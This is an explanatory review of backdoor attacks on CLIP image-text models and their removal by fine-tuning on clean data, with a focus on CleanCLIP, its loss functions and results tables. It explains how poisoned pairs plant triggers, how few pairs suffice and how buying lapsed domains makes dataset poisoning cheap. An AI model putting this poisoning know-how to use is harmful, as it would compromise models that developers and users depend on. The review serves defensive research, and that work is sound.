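# Removing backdoors from CLIP models by fine-tuning on clean data

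## What is a backdoor in a CLIP model, and how is its removal measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) models are machine-learning models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released the first ones in 2021. People use them to find images by description and to sort images into categories, and developers reuse the image half of CLIP in larger systems that answer questions about pictures. Training a CLIP model takes millions of captioned images, which developers gather from the web without checking each one by hand. An attacker who gets a few doctored image-caption pairs into that collection can plant a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The backdoored model handles ordinary photographs about as well as an untampered one, but it assigns photographs with the trigger to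 a class the attacker chose, called the target label, which is "banana" in most experiments.

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper repairs. Most of these fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on a modest set of clean image-text pairs. Later researchers usually compare their methods with CleanCLIP, published in 2023. Judging a repair is difficult because a backdoor can remain in the model after its effects stop showing.

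### Encoders, contrastive loss and zero-shot classification

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is a vector of length one. Image and text embeddings lie in the same space, so one can compare an image directly with a caption by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together, from random starting weights, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

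The training objective is the contrastive loss. For a batch of N pairs, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write it in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j, T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j, T_k\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k, T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j, T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

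Here I_j and T_j are the embeddings of the j-th image and its caption, the angle brackets denote cosine similarity, and τ is a trainable number called the temperature. For each image, the fraction in the first sum compares its similarity to its own caption with its similarity to every caption in the batch. This fraction behaves like the probability of matching the image with the right caption. The second sum does the same for each caption over all the images. The loss is small when these probabilities are close to one, so training pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes those of all other pairings in the batch apart.

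Suppose a batch has two pairs and the temperature is 0.07, the starting value Radford and colleagues used. If an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, the fraction is about 0.95, and the image adds about 0.06 to the total before the division by 2N. If the two similarities are swapped, the fraction drops to about 0.05 and the image adds about 2.9. A mismatched pair therefore has a strong effect on the weights. Real batches are much larger; OpenAI's held 32,768 pairs.

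To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a banana", embeds all the captions, and picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's. The classes can be chosen freely because CLIP's training doesn't use a fixed list of categories. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy this way. Averaging the embeddings of 80 caption templates raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the single default template.

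### How a poisoned pair ties a mark to a label

Backdoors are older than CLIP. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. In their scenario, a customer receives a trained network from someone else and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private set of ordinary images, a check that a backdoored network passes.

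To backdoor an ordinary classifier, an attacker can add a trigger to some training images and give them a false label. CLIP trains on captions instead of labels, and *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to show that the attack also works on CLIP. Each poisoned pair combines an arbitrary training image, with the trigger added, and a caption that names the target label. If the target label is "banana", for example, the image might show a dog, a kitchen or a street, but the caption would mention a banana.

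The contrastive loss penalises the model when the two embeddings of a pair lie far apart, whether the pair is poisoned or genuine. The contents of the poisoned images vary and have nothing to do with bananas, so the model can't use them to lower this penalty. But the poisoned images all contain the mark, and their captions all contain the target label, so the image encoder can lower the loss on every poisoned pair at once by mapping any image with the mark close to the banana captions. This barely raises the loss on the clean pairs, because the mark does not occur in them and real photographs of bananas still match banana captions.

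The model could also lower the loss by moving the caption embeddings towards those of the images with the trigger, which would damage the text encoder without giving the attacker a working backdoor. Carlini and Terzis argue that varied captions prevent this, because shifting one kind of image is easier than shifting many different sentences. In their backdoored models, two unrelated images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images.

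Bansal and colleagues took 500 ImageNet photographs, added the trigger to a copy of each, and measured the distance between the embeddings of original and copy as 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction and 2 means they are at right angles. The average distance was 0.4 in a model trained on clean data and 1.62 in the backdoored model, so the backdoored encoder had discarded nearly everything about the photograph except the trigger. The triggered images were also far from photographs of real bananas, which stayed with the other clean images at a distance of about 1.5. The backdoor links the trigger to the banana *captions*, which is enough to decide a zero-shot classification.

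*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular test image, while a backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger. Targeted poisoning needs far less poisoned data; Carlini and Terzis achieved a 40% success rate with three poisoned pairs in 3 million. The 0.0001% figure that appears in this literature refers to targeted poisoning, not backdoors.

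### How many poisoned pairs it takes

Most of the experiments use Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about three million image-caption pairs from the web. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained a model on 3 million pairs, 75 of them poisoned (0.0025%), and it assigned 95.26% of triggered test images to the target label. The rate was 98.1% with 300 poisoned pairs and 99.94% with 1,500.

Two years earlier, Carlini and Terzis had reached only about 50% with 300 pairs on the same dataset. Neither team tested what causes the gap. The position of the trigger does not explain it. Carlini and Terzis kept their patch in one corner and found that 75 pairs with randomly placed patches had almost no effect, whereas Bansal and colleagues placed theirs at random and succeeded with 75. Training length is a likelier reason. Bansal and colleagues made roughly 17 times as many updates to the weights, with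 64 passes over the data in batches of 128, compared with 30 passes in batches of 1,024 for Carlini and Terzis. Either way, the 75-pair result applies to one training recipe rather than to CLIP models in general.

The absolute number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share, so adding clean data to the original training set is weak protection. When Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned pairs and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only when the dataset exceeded a million pairs. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. Nearly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger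 ones trained on 20 times as much clean data.

An outsider could get that many pairs into a real dataset by buying lapsed web domains, according to Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image datasets are usually lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have lapsed. Whoever buys one controls the images that people receive from it when they next download the dataset. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million pairs. For CC3M, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.08% of the images, or about 2,600, which is far more than 75. The buyer can't change the captions, but any large dataset already contains captions that mention the target. In a simulated targeted poisoning attack on one model, which did not include a trigger, replacing 1,000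 images changed the classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. After they warned the maintainers of the ten datasets in the study, six adopted integrity checks. But backdoors can arise without an attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a birthday-cake image in CC3M that seems to act as an accidental trigger, and the effect also appeared in a publicly released model with different training data. This is a small problem for the removal experiments, many of which treat CC3M as clean apart from the poison that the researchers add.

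### The standard triggers

Bansal and colleagues tested four triggers, and much later work reuses them:

- **BadNet** is a small square of random noise pasted onto the image, after the patches of Gu and colleagues.
- **Blended** is a faint layer of noise over the whole image, an approach that goes back to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.
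- **WaNet** is a slight, smooth warp of the whole image, which people rarely notice, according to *WaNet* (2021).
- **Label-consistent** triggers go only on images whose captions already mention the target, so that picture and caption agree and inspection shows nothing wrong; Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, devised the idea for ordinary classifiers.

With 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M, the BadNet, Blended and WaNet triggers each worked on more than 99% of test images, while the label-consistent trigger worked on 83.58%. The lower rate is consistent with the image's contents affecting how the backdoor works. Label-consistent images often contain a real banana that fits the caption, so the model can match the two while relying less on the trigger.

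### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers score a removal method with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, using zero-shot classification unless a paper states otherwise. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. A good method lowers the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy the same. Both measures are necessary because, for example, replacing all the weights with random numbers would remove the backdoor but also make the model useless.

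The test images come from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes (*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, 2026), or 50 per class. To measure the attack success rate for "banana", the experimenter leaves out the 50 real bananas, adds the trigger to the other 49,950 images, and calculates the percentage that the model labels as bananas. After CleanCLIP, the BadNet backdoor of Bansal and colleagues still had an attack success rate of 10.46%. The repaired model therefore labelled about 5,225 of the images with the trigger (0.1046 × 49,950) as bananas, compared with about 49,920 before the repair.

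A model that guessed at random among 1,000 classes would label about 50 of those images as bananas, a rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's CLIP, which Bansal and colleagues tested before poisoning it, had a rate of 0%. A rate of 10.46% is a great improvement but still far above the untampered model's. An attacker who can choose which photograph to mark would have thousands that the model labels as bananas.

Papers differ slightly in which images they count towards the attack success rate. The definitions in Bansal and colleagues' paper and in *GARD* (2026), a recent removal method, exclude images that belong to the target class. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) describes the rate simply as the percentage of triggered samples for which the model outputs the target. The difference hardly matters on ImageNet. Including all 50 real banana images would raise the rate from 10.46% to 10.55%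 if the model recognised every one. On a dataset with ten classes, where a tenth of the images may belong to the target class, this choice could shift the result by several points. Both measures have more serious weaknesses, which concern the choice of test images and triggers.

### What the defender has to work with

In the usual scenario, the defender has a finished model, its weights, and some image-caption pairs free of poison. Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 clean pairs in their main experiments, about 3.3% of the original training set. Singh and colleagues used 250,000, which is 1/1,600 of the data used to train OpenAI's CLIP. They estimate that fine-tuning at this scale costs 100 to 1,000 times less than training from scratch.

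The defender does not know what the trigger looks like or which label it leads to, has no examples of the poisoned pairs, and often does not know whether the model has a backdoor at all. The defender therefore cannot train the model on triggered images with correct captions, and cannot compute the attack success rate. Researchers can compute it only because they planted the backdoor themselves. Someone repairing a downloaded model can measure only its clean accuracy, which a backdoored model also does well on. A method that works only after its settings have been tuned against a known trigger is thus less useful than its scores suggest.

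The pairs used for fine-tuning are themselves only assumed to be clean. Bansal and colleagues made this assumption about the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022. A defender who has to verify a quarter of a million pairs faces, on a smaller scale, the same problem that let poisoned pairs into the original training data.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), by contrast, assumes a defender with no access to the weights or the training data. Such a defence may prevent a backdoor from doing harm, but it leaves the model unchanged.

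### Two test beds with different scores

Researchers have to make their own backdoored models. They either train a small CLIP model from scratch on CC3M with poisoned pairs mixed in, or take OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million pairs, and briefly fine-tune it on data that includes poisoned pairs. The table gives typical figures, before removal, for the BadNet trigger with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The first two columns come from Bansal and colleagues and the third from Singh and colleagues.

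| | From scratch (2023) | OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned (2023) | OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data containing the poison | about 3 million pairs | 500,000 pairs | about 400,000 pairs |
| Poisoned pairs | 1,500 (0.05%) | 1,500 (0.3%) | 2,000 (0.5%) |
| Passes over that data | 64 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean accuracy | 19.06% | 58.4% | 57.5% |
| Attack success rate | 99.94% | 94.6% | 99.2% |
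| Clean pairs for removal | 100,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The clean accuracy in the first column is low because three million pairs are too few to train a strong CLIP model, not because of the poison. Bansal and colleagues note that models others trained on CC3M without poison have similar accuracy. OpenAI's model scored 59.6% before the poisoning, and planting the backdoor lowered its accuracy by about one point.

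Scores from the two test beds are not comparable. A loss of one percentage point means 500 more misclassified images for either model, but that is about a twentieth of the small model's accuracy and only about a sixtieth of OpenAI's. The small model learned the association between mark and label along with everything else, while OpenAI's model learned it in a brief period of added training, when it could already recognize bananas. A backdoor added late might be easier to remove, but the poisoned share of the data is six to ten times higher for OpenAI's model, which could make removal harder. The two test beds also use different amounts of clean data for removal.

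The two constructions also represent different attackers. Training from scratch on poisoned data imitates someone who tampered with web data before the model existed. Fine-tuning a public model imitates someone who downloads it, poisons it and puts it back online, which is how Bansal and colleagues present their second experiment. Singh and colleagues also poison a finished model, but they do so to save computing time, and the attacker they have in mind is the first kind, who touches only the data. Training a single CLIP model on CC3M takes roughly 100 GPU-hours, according to Carlini and Terzis, and a thorough study needs dozens of models.

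Neither test bed reproduces the case that matters most in practice, a model the size of OpenAI's CLIP trained on poisoned data from the start. Recent work tends to use the second test bed. For example, *GARD* (November 2026) runs its attacks and defences on OpenAI's CLIP encoders.

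## How does CleanCLIP work, and why is ordinary fine-tuning not enough?

Ordinary fine-tuning continues training the backdoored model on clean image-text pairs, with the same contrastive loss as before. When Bansal and colleagues tried this with 100,000 clean pairs on the small model they had trained on poisoned CC3M data, the attack success rate of the BadNet trigger fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%. CleanCLIP, the method they proposed instead, uses the same pairs but adds a self-supervised loss, which compares images only with images and texts only with texts. It lowered the rate to 10.46%.

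### Why clean pairs can leave a backdoor in place

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not directly penalise the backdoor. Clean pairs never contain the trigger, so the loss on them does not depend on how the model responds to it. If two models agreed on every ordinary photograph, but one also mapped any image with the trigger to "banana", both would have the same loss on clean data. Fine-tuning may still weaken the backdoor, but only as a side effect of fitting the clean pairs.

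Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, put this into a formula for ordinary image classifiers. A defender who knew the trigger Δ and the target label ŷ would choose weights θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x+\Delta),\hat{y})\right]$$

The first term is the clean loss, which is low when the model labels ordinary images correctly. The second is the backdoor loss, which is low when images with the trigger receive the target label. It is subtracted because the defender wants it to be high. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the clean loss, because the defender can't compute the backdoor loss without the trigger.

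To see how the backdoor loss changes during fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with four different backdoors. They then measured the losses along a straight line in weight space, from the backdoored model through the fine-tuned one to twice that distance. Between the two models, the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every trigger except BadNet. Past the fine-tuned model, the backdoor loss rose steeply and the attack success rate dropped, with little increase in the clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

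A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the backdoored weights lie at a minimum of the backdoor loss, where its slope is zero. Let δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, H the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, and t the distance travelled as a multiple of δ. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0)\approx\frac{t^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

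The backdoor loss therefore grows with the square of the distance, so a model that moves half as far raises it only a quarter as much. Gentle fine-tuning, which a defender would choose to protect clean accuracy, is the least likely to remove the backdoor. Moving further doesn't guarantee removal either, because if the backdoor loss is flat in the direction of δ, the right-hand side is zero however far the weights go. Clean training may well move in such directions, since *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task were orthogonal, so that a small step that improves one hardly affects the other.

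The absence of the trigger from the clean data only partly explains why ordinary fine-tuning fails. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This works even though the clean data doesn't contain the trigger, because training ends at that lowest point, the clean model, wherever it starts. A neural network's loss has many low points, some with the backdoor and some without, and fine-tuning tends to settle in one close to where it began.

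### The CleanCLIP loss and recipe

CleanCLIP adds a loss that makes each encoder match an input with an altered copy of itself. Write Ĩ_j for the embedding of an altered copy of the j-th image and T̃_j for that of an altered copy of its caption. For a batch of N pairs, the self-supervised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

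It has the same form as the contrastive loss, but no term in it connects an image with a text. In a batch of 64, the loss is low if each photograph is much more similar to its own altered copy than to the altered copies of the other 63, and likewise for the captions. The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_{C}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_{S}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

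Both weights are 1 by default.

The backdoor links the mark in images to the word "banana" in captions. Training each encoder on its own kind of data should weaken that link by making an image's embedding depend on what the photograph shows. CleanCLIP keeps the contrastive loss in the sum because zero-shot classification needs the two encoders to stay aligned with each other.

This motivates the method more than it explains why it works. Neither the self-supervised loss nor the contrastive loss is computed on images containing the trigger, so both can affect the backdoor only indirectly. The self-supervised loss might change the image encoder so much that the trigger no longer dominates its output. Or some of the augmentations it uses might happen to resemble the trigger, which would fit CleanCLIP's weaker results against structured triggers such as stripes.

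The standard recipe alters images with AutoAugment, a ready-made collection of strong distortions such as rotations and colour changes. It alters captions with EDA (easy data augmentation), which swaps, deletes or inserts words and replaces some with synonyms. Training makes 10 passes over 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M in batches of 64, which is about 15,600 updates, compared with roughly 1.5 million in the original training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, is 0.00001, a fiftieth of the original rate. Singh and colleagues estimate that each update takes 1.5 times as much computation as in standard CLIP training, because the altered copies also have to go through both encoders.

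### What each part of the loss contributes

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored models with each loss separately and with both together. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Contrastive loss only | Self-supervised loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.06 / 99.94 | 18.49 / 99.8 | 13.05 / 0.9 | 18.10 / 10.46 |
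| Blended | 18.33 / 99.45 | 17.83 / 99.0 | 11.09 / 0.5 | 18.14 / 9.8 |
| WaNet | 18.83 / 99.17 | 17.87 / 98.0 | 12.79 / 0.02 | 18.69 / 0.1 |
| Label-consistent | 19.33 / 83.58 | 18.43 / 70.12 | 13.43 / 0.9 | 18.99 / 11.08 |

Fine-tuning with only the self-supervised loss brought the attack success rate below 1% for every trigger, but the models lost 30 to 40% of their clean accuracy. The two encoders drifted apart because the loss had no term that pairs images with captions. This drift may explain some of the fall in attack success, since an attack succeeds only if the triggered image's embedding still matches the banana caption. Drift can't explain the whole fall, though, because the backdoor almost disappeared while much of the alignment survived. An accuracy of 13% is still about 130 times what random guessing would give.

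Using both losses kept nearly all the clean accuracy but removed the backdoors less completely. Only WaNet's success rate fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing. The other three triggers still worked on roughly one image in ten.

Combining the two losses helps only once the poisoned pairs are gone. When Bansal and colleagues used both losses to train a new model on the poisoned data, BadNet still succeeded on 90.72% of images, Blended on 99.16% and WaNet on 88.42%. Only the label-consistent trigger failed. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, Verma et al. (2025) also found CleanCLIP ineffective on models originally trained with stronger objectives.

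### Ordinary fine-tuning works better on OpenAI's CLIP

Bansal and colleagues also tested CleanCLIP on OpenAI's CLIP, after planting a BadNet backdoor in it by fine-tuning. With 250,000 clean pairs and a learning rate of 1e-6, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. The model still classified about 8,500 of the 49,950 triggered test images as bananas. The researchers did not report a run with the contrastive loss alone on this model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the self-supervised loss.

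Two later papers include that comparison. *InverTune* (2025) compares the removal method of that name with several others on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, with "mushroom" as the target label. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) used two OpenAI models of a different design, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. They ran both kinds of fine-tuning with CleanCLIP's original settings, so the runs differed only in the self-supervised loss. Each cell gives the attack success rate before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with the contrastive loss only, and after CleanCLIP.

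| Model | BadNet | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (*InverTune* (2025)) | 87.73 / 33.67 / 4.62 | 96.35 / 64.10 / 52.36 | 96.18 / 58.38 / 24.98 |
| ViT-B/32 (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | 84.48 / 13.72 / 4.11 | 99.67 / 2.01 / 0.05 | 93.12 / 0.05 / 0.04 |
| ViT-L/14 (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | 99.93 / 58.04 / 1.38 | 99.94 / 14.28 / 0.27 | 99.80 / 37.74 / 0.07 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs hardly weakens backdoors in the small CC3M models, but this does not hold in general. On ViT-B/32, it removed the WaNet backdoor as completely as CleanCLIP did. CleanCLIP did better in every other case, and its advantage was greatest on the largest model.

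The difference most likely comes from how each backdoor got into the model. The small models learned their backdoors over 64 passes at a learning rate of 5e-4, and the repair then used a rate fifty times lower. Abdelraheem and colleagues planted their backdoor in an already trained model at a rate of 1e-6 and repaired it at a rate ten times higher. If a backdoor fades as the weights move away from where it was learned, the second repair should work far better, and it did. But the encoders and the amount of earlier training also differed, and no one varied only the learning rate used to plant the backdoor.

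Singh and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP owes its success to the learning rate and not to its self-supervised loss. They tested it on OpenAI's ResNet-50 with a striped patch as the backdoor trigger, running CleanCLIP for five passes at each of three learning rates. The attack success rate was 89.1% at 1e-5, 62.3% at 2e-5 and 16.8% at 3e-5, while clean accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.0% and then 49.8%. When they raised the weight of the self-supervised loss, to as much as 1,000, the attack success rate stayed about the same.

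This is good evidence about stripes, but not about the standard triggers. In the ViT-L/14 runs, the learning rate was the same with and without the self-supervised loss, and adding the loss cut BadNet's success rate from 58.04% to 1.38%. So the loss helps against random-noise patches, though not against stripes. It might work partly by moving the weights further from their starting point. Testing this would require comparing models trained with and without the loss whose weights had moved equally far.

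Moving the weights further lowers clean accuracy in either case. On ViT-B/32, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.69% to 51.41%. The self-supervised loss did not cause the drop, because accuracy after BadNet removal was the same 51.41% without it. Small batches may have contributed. *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further contrastive training in batches of 512 lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on every dataset tested, and attributes this partly to the batch size. In a batch of 64, the model has to distinguish each image's caption from 63 wrong ones, compared with 32,767 in OpenAI's original training. It can do well on this easier task while losing some of the finer distinctions it had learned.

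CleanCLIP's scores also vary a good deal between laboratories. Using OpenAI's ResNet-50 and the Blended trigger, Singh and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 19.5% after CleanCLIP, while *InverTune* reported 52.36%. The two tests used different poisoned data, target labels and settings. A published rate for CleanCLIP therefore describes one particular run, and the choice of settings can make an already weak baseline look worse.

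### Loss weight, clean data and poisoning rate

On their small models, Bansal and colleagues kept the weight of the contrastive loss at 1 and raised the weight of the self-supervised loss from 0.5 to 8. Each increase lowered the Blended trigger's attack success rate, with little change in clean accuracy. A weight of 8 also lowered BadNet's success rate, from 10.46% to 7.7%. A defender could therefore set the weight high without knowing the trigger, although this does not help against the striped patch.

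The amount of clean data mattered mostly for patches:

| Attack success rate after CleanCLIP | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 53.00% | 50.32% | 10.46% |
| Label-consistent | 27.52% | 20.28% | 11.08% |
| Blended | 5.9% | 1.74% | 7.2% |
| WaNet | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The BadNet and label-consistent attacks both use a small patch, and removing their backdoors took the full 100,000 clean pairs. The Blended overlay and the WaNet warp cover the whole image and are harder for people to spot, but their backdoors were nearly gone after 10,000 pairs.

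If every run made the default ten passes, the run with 10,000 pairs had a tenth as many updates as the run with 100,000, so some of the benefit of more data may come from longer training. The figures are also noisy. Results for Blended get worse between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, and the same paper gives its final rate as 7.2% here but 9.8% in the main comparison.

The difference between patches and overlays also doesn't hold for every model. In *InverTune*'s ResNet-50 results, CleanCLIP nearly removed the BadNet patch backdoor but left the Blended overlay working on more than half the images. Bansal and colleagues' finding is best read as applying to small models that learned the backdoor from scratch.

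The clean pairs can come from outside the original dataset. Bansal and colleagues replaced the CC3M pairs with 100,000 from MSCOCO, a set of photographs with captions written for research, or from SBU Captions, a set of captioned photographs from the web. Averaged over the four triggers, the attack success rate was 9.76% with MSCOCO and 6.92% with SBU, but the better dataset depended on the trigger. BadNet's success rate was 29.31% with MSCOCO and 2.5% with SBU, while Blended's was 0% with MSCOCO and 19.74% with SBU. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell which dataset will work better against it.

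Clean accuracy fell from about 19% before the repair to about 15% with either source. Bansal and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the new pairs and CC3M. But these runs also used a self-supervised weight of 8 and a learning rate of 5e-4, fifty times the usual one. Given what a higher learning rate did to OpenAI's CLIP, the learning rate could explain some of the lost accuracy and some of the backdoor removal.

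Heavier poisoning makes a backdoor harder to remove. After CleanCLIP, the BadNet attack still succeeded 2.38% of the time with 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M, 3.66% with 300, and 7.7% with 1,500. All three backdoors had succeeded more than 95% of the time before the repair, so models that look equally compromised can differ in how well CleanCLIP repairs them.

The share of poisoned pairs in the training set seems to matter, as does their number. Bansal and colleagues kept 1,500 poisoned pairs but reduced the original training set to 500,000 pairs, and CleanCLIP then removed the backdoor less effectively. Their paper is inconsistent about which self-supervised weight this comparison used, but the trend holds for both candidates. With a weight of 1, the attack success rate after CleanCLIP was 24.66% for the smaller training set and 10.46% for the full one. With a weight of 8, it was about 14% and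 7.7%. A smaller training set also yields a weaker model, which may explain part of the difference.

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports the opposite trend in ordinary classifiers, where fine-tuning is less reliable at low poisoning rates. When 10% of the training images carried the trigger, the classifier represented them quite separately from clean images, and retraining its last layer was enough to remove the backdoor. At 1%, the representations of the two kinds of image were mixed together, and retraining the last layer failed. All the poisoning rates in the CLIP experiments are below 1%, and CleanCLIP retrains both encoders in full, so the two findings may apply to different situations. They do suggest that one shouldn't assume that a rule about poisoning rates in classifiers also holds for CLIP.

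### How far the trigger still moves an image

Attack success rates count only the images that end up with the target label. The distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its triggered copy, d = 2 − 2cos, also registers smaller effects. Bansal and colleagues measured it again after each repair, with the Blended trigger. Because both embeddings have length one, d is the square of the ordinary straight-line distance between them. Solving for the cosine gives 1 − d/2, which also works for averages:

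| Model | Average distance | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Backdoored | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Backdoored, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.715 |
| Backdoored, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.645 |

The trigger has some effect even on a model with no backdoor, because a layer of noise changes what is visible in a photograph. The baseline for comparison is therefore that model's distance of 0.40, not zero. The backdoor added 1.22 to this distance, and CleanCLIP removed 1.05 of that increase, or 86%.

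The remaining 0.17 means that, on average, the trigger still moves an image further than it would in the never-poisoned model. This doesn't mean that 14% of the backdoor is left, because the average doesn't show how the extra movement is spread across the photographs. The average would be 0.57 if the trigger kept its full effect on 14% of the photographs and had only its normal effect on the rest, or if every photograph moved slightly more than normal. The difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

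The distance also doesn't show which way the trigger moves an image's embedding. A triggered image becomes a "banana" only if its embedding moves towards the banana caption, so a large movement in another direction doesn't cause this error. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, the distance was 0.71, larger than after CleanCLIP, but the attack success rate was 0%. That rate comes from a newly trained classifier instead of captions, so the comparison is not exact. A short movement towards the banana caption can also be enough to change the label of a photograph that was already close to the boundary. Bansal and colleagues did not report how far the trigger still moves images towards the banana caption, which would have been more informative.

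Another measurement is harder to interpret. CleanCLIP reduced the average distance between triggered images and photographs of real bananas from about 1.5 to 0.5. On these figures, triggered photographs of other things were closer to real bananas than to their own originals, which were 0.57 away. The triggered images may have rejoined the ordinary ones, but that alone wouldn't explain this difference. Either the trigger still pulled images towards bananas, or fine-tuning had drawn all the image embeddings closer together. The distance between bananas and unmarked photographs in the cleaned model would show which, but the paper doesn't report it.

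### Supervised fine-tuning and what it costs

A defender who needs CLIP for one fixed task can instead drop the captions and train the image encoder as an ordinary classifier. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, in ten passes at a learning rate of 1e-4. The attack success rate fell to 0% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet, and to 0.17% for the label-consistent trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 41%. The original model scored 19% without having received any labelled examples, so the two figures measure different abilities.

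Fine-tuning on only 5,000 labelled images, five per class, reduced the attack success rate to 0% for all four triggers. The number of poisoned pairs in the original training data made almost no difference. Accuracy did depend on the amount of labelled data, and with 5,000 images it was under 13%, lower than the backdoored model had achieved without any labels. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder forgets much of what it learned in its original training, even when the new dataset is small. The backdoor would then disappear along with other things the encoder had learned. Changing the encoder seems essential, since a linear classifier trained on top of the unchanged encoder remains vulnerable to the attack.

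The defender gives up CLIP's open vocabulary, its ability to recognise any category that a caption can describe. The new classifier can only choose among the classes in its training labels. The image encoder changes while the text encoder does not, so images and captions no longer match as well. Bansal and colleagues did not test how much zero-shot ability remained.

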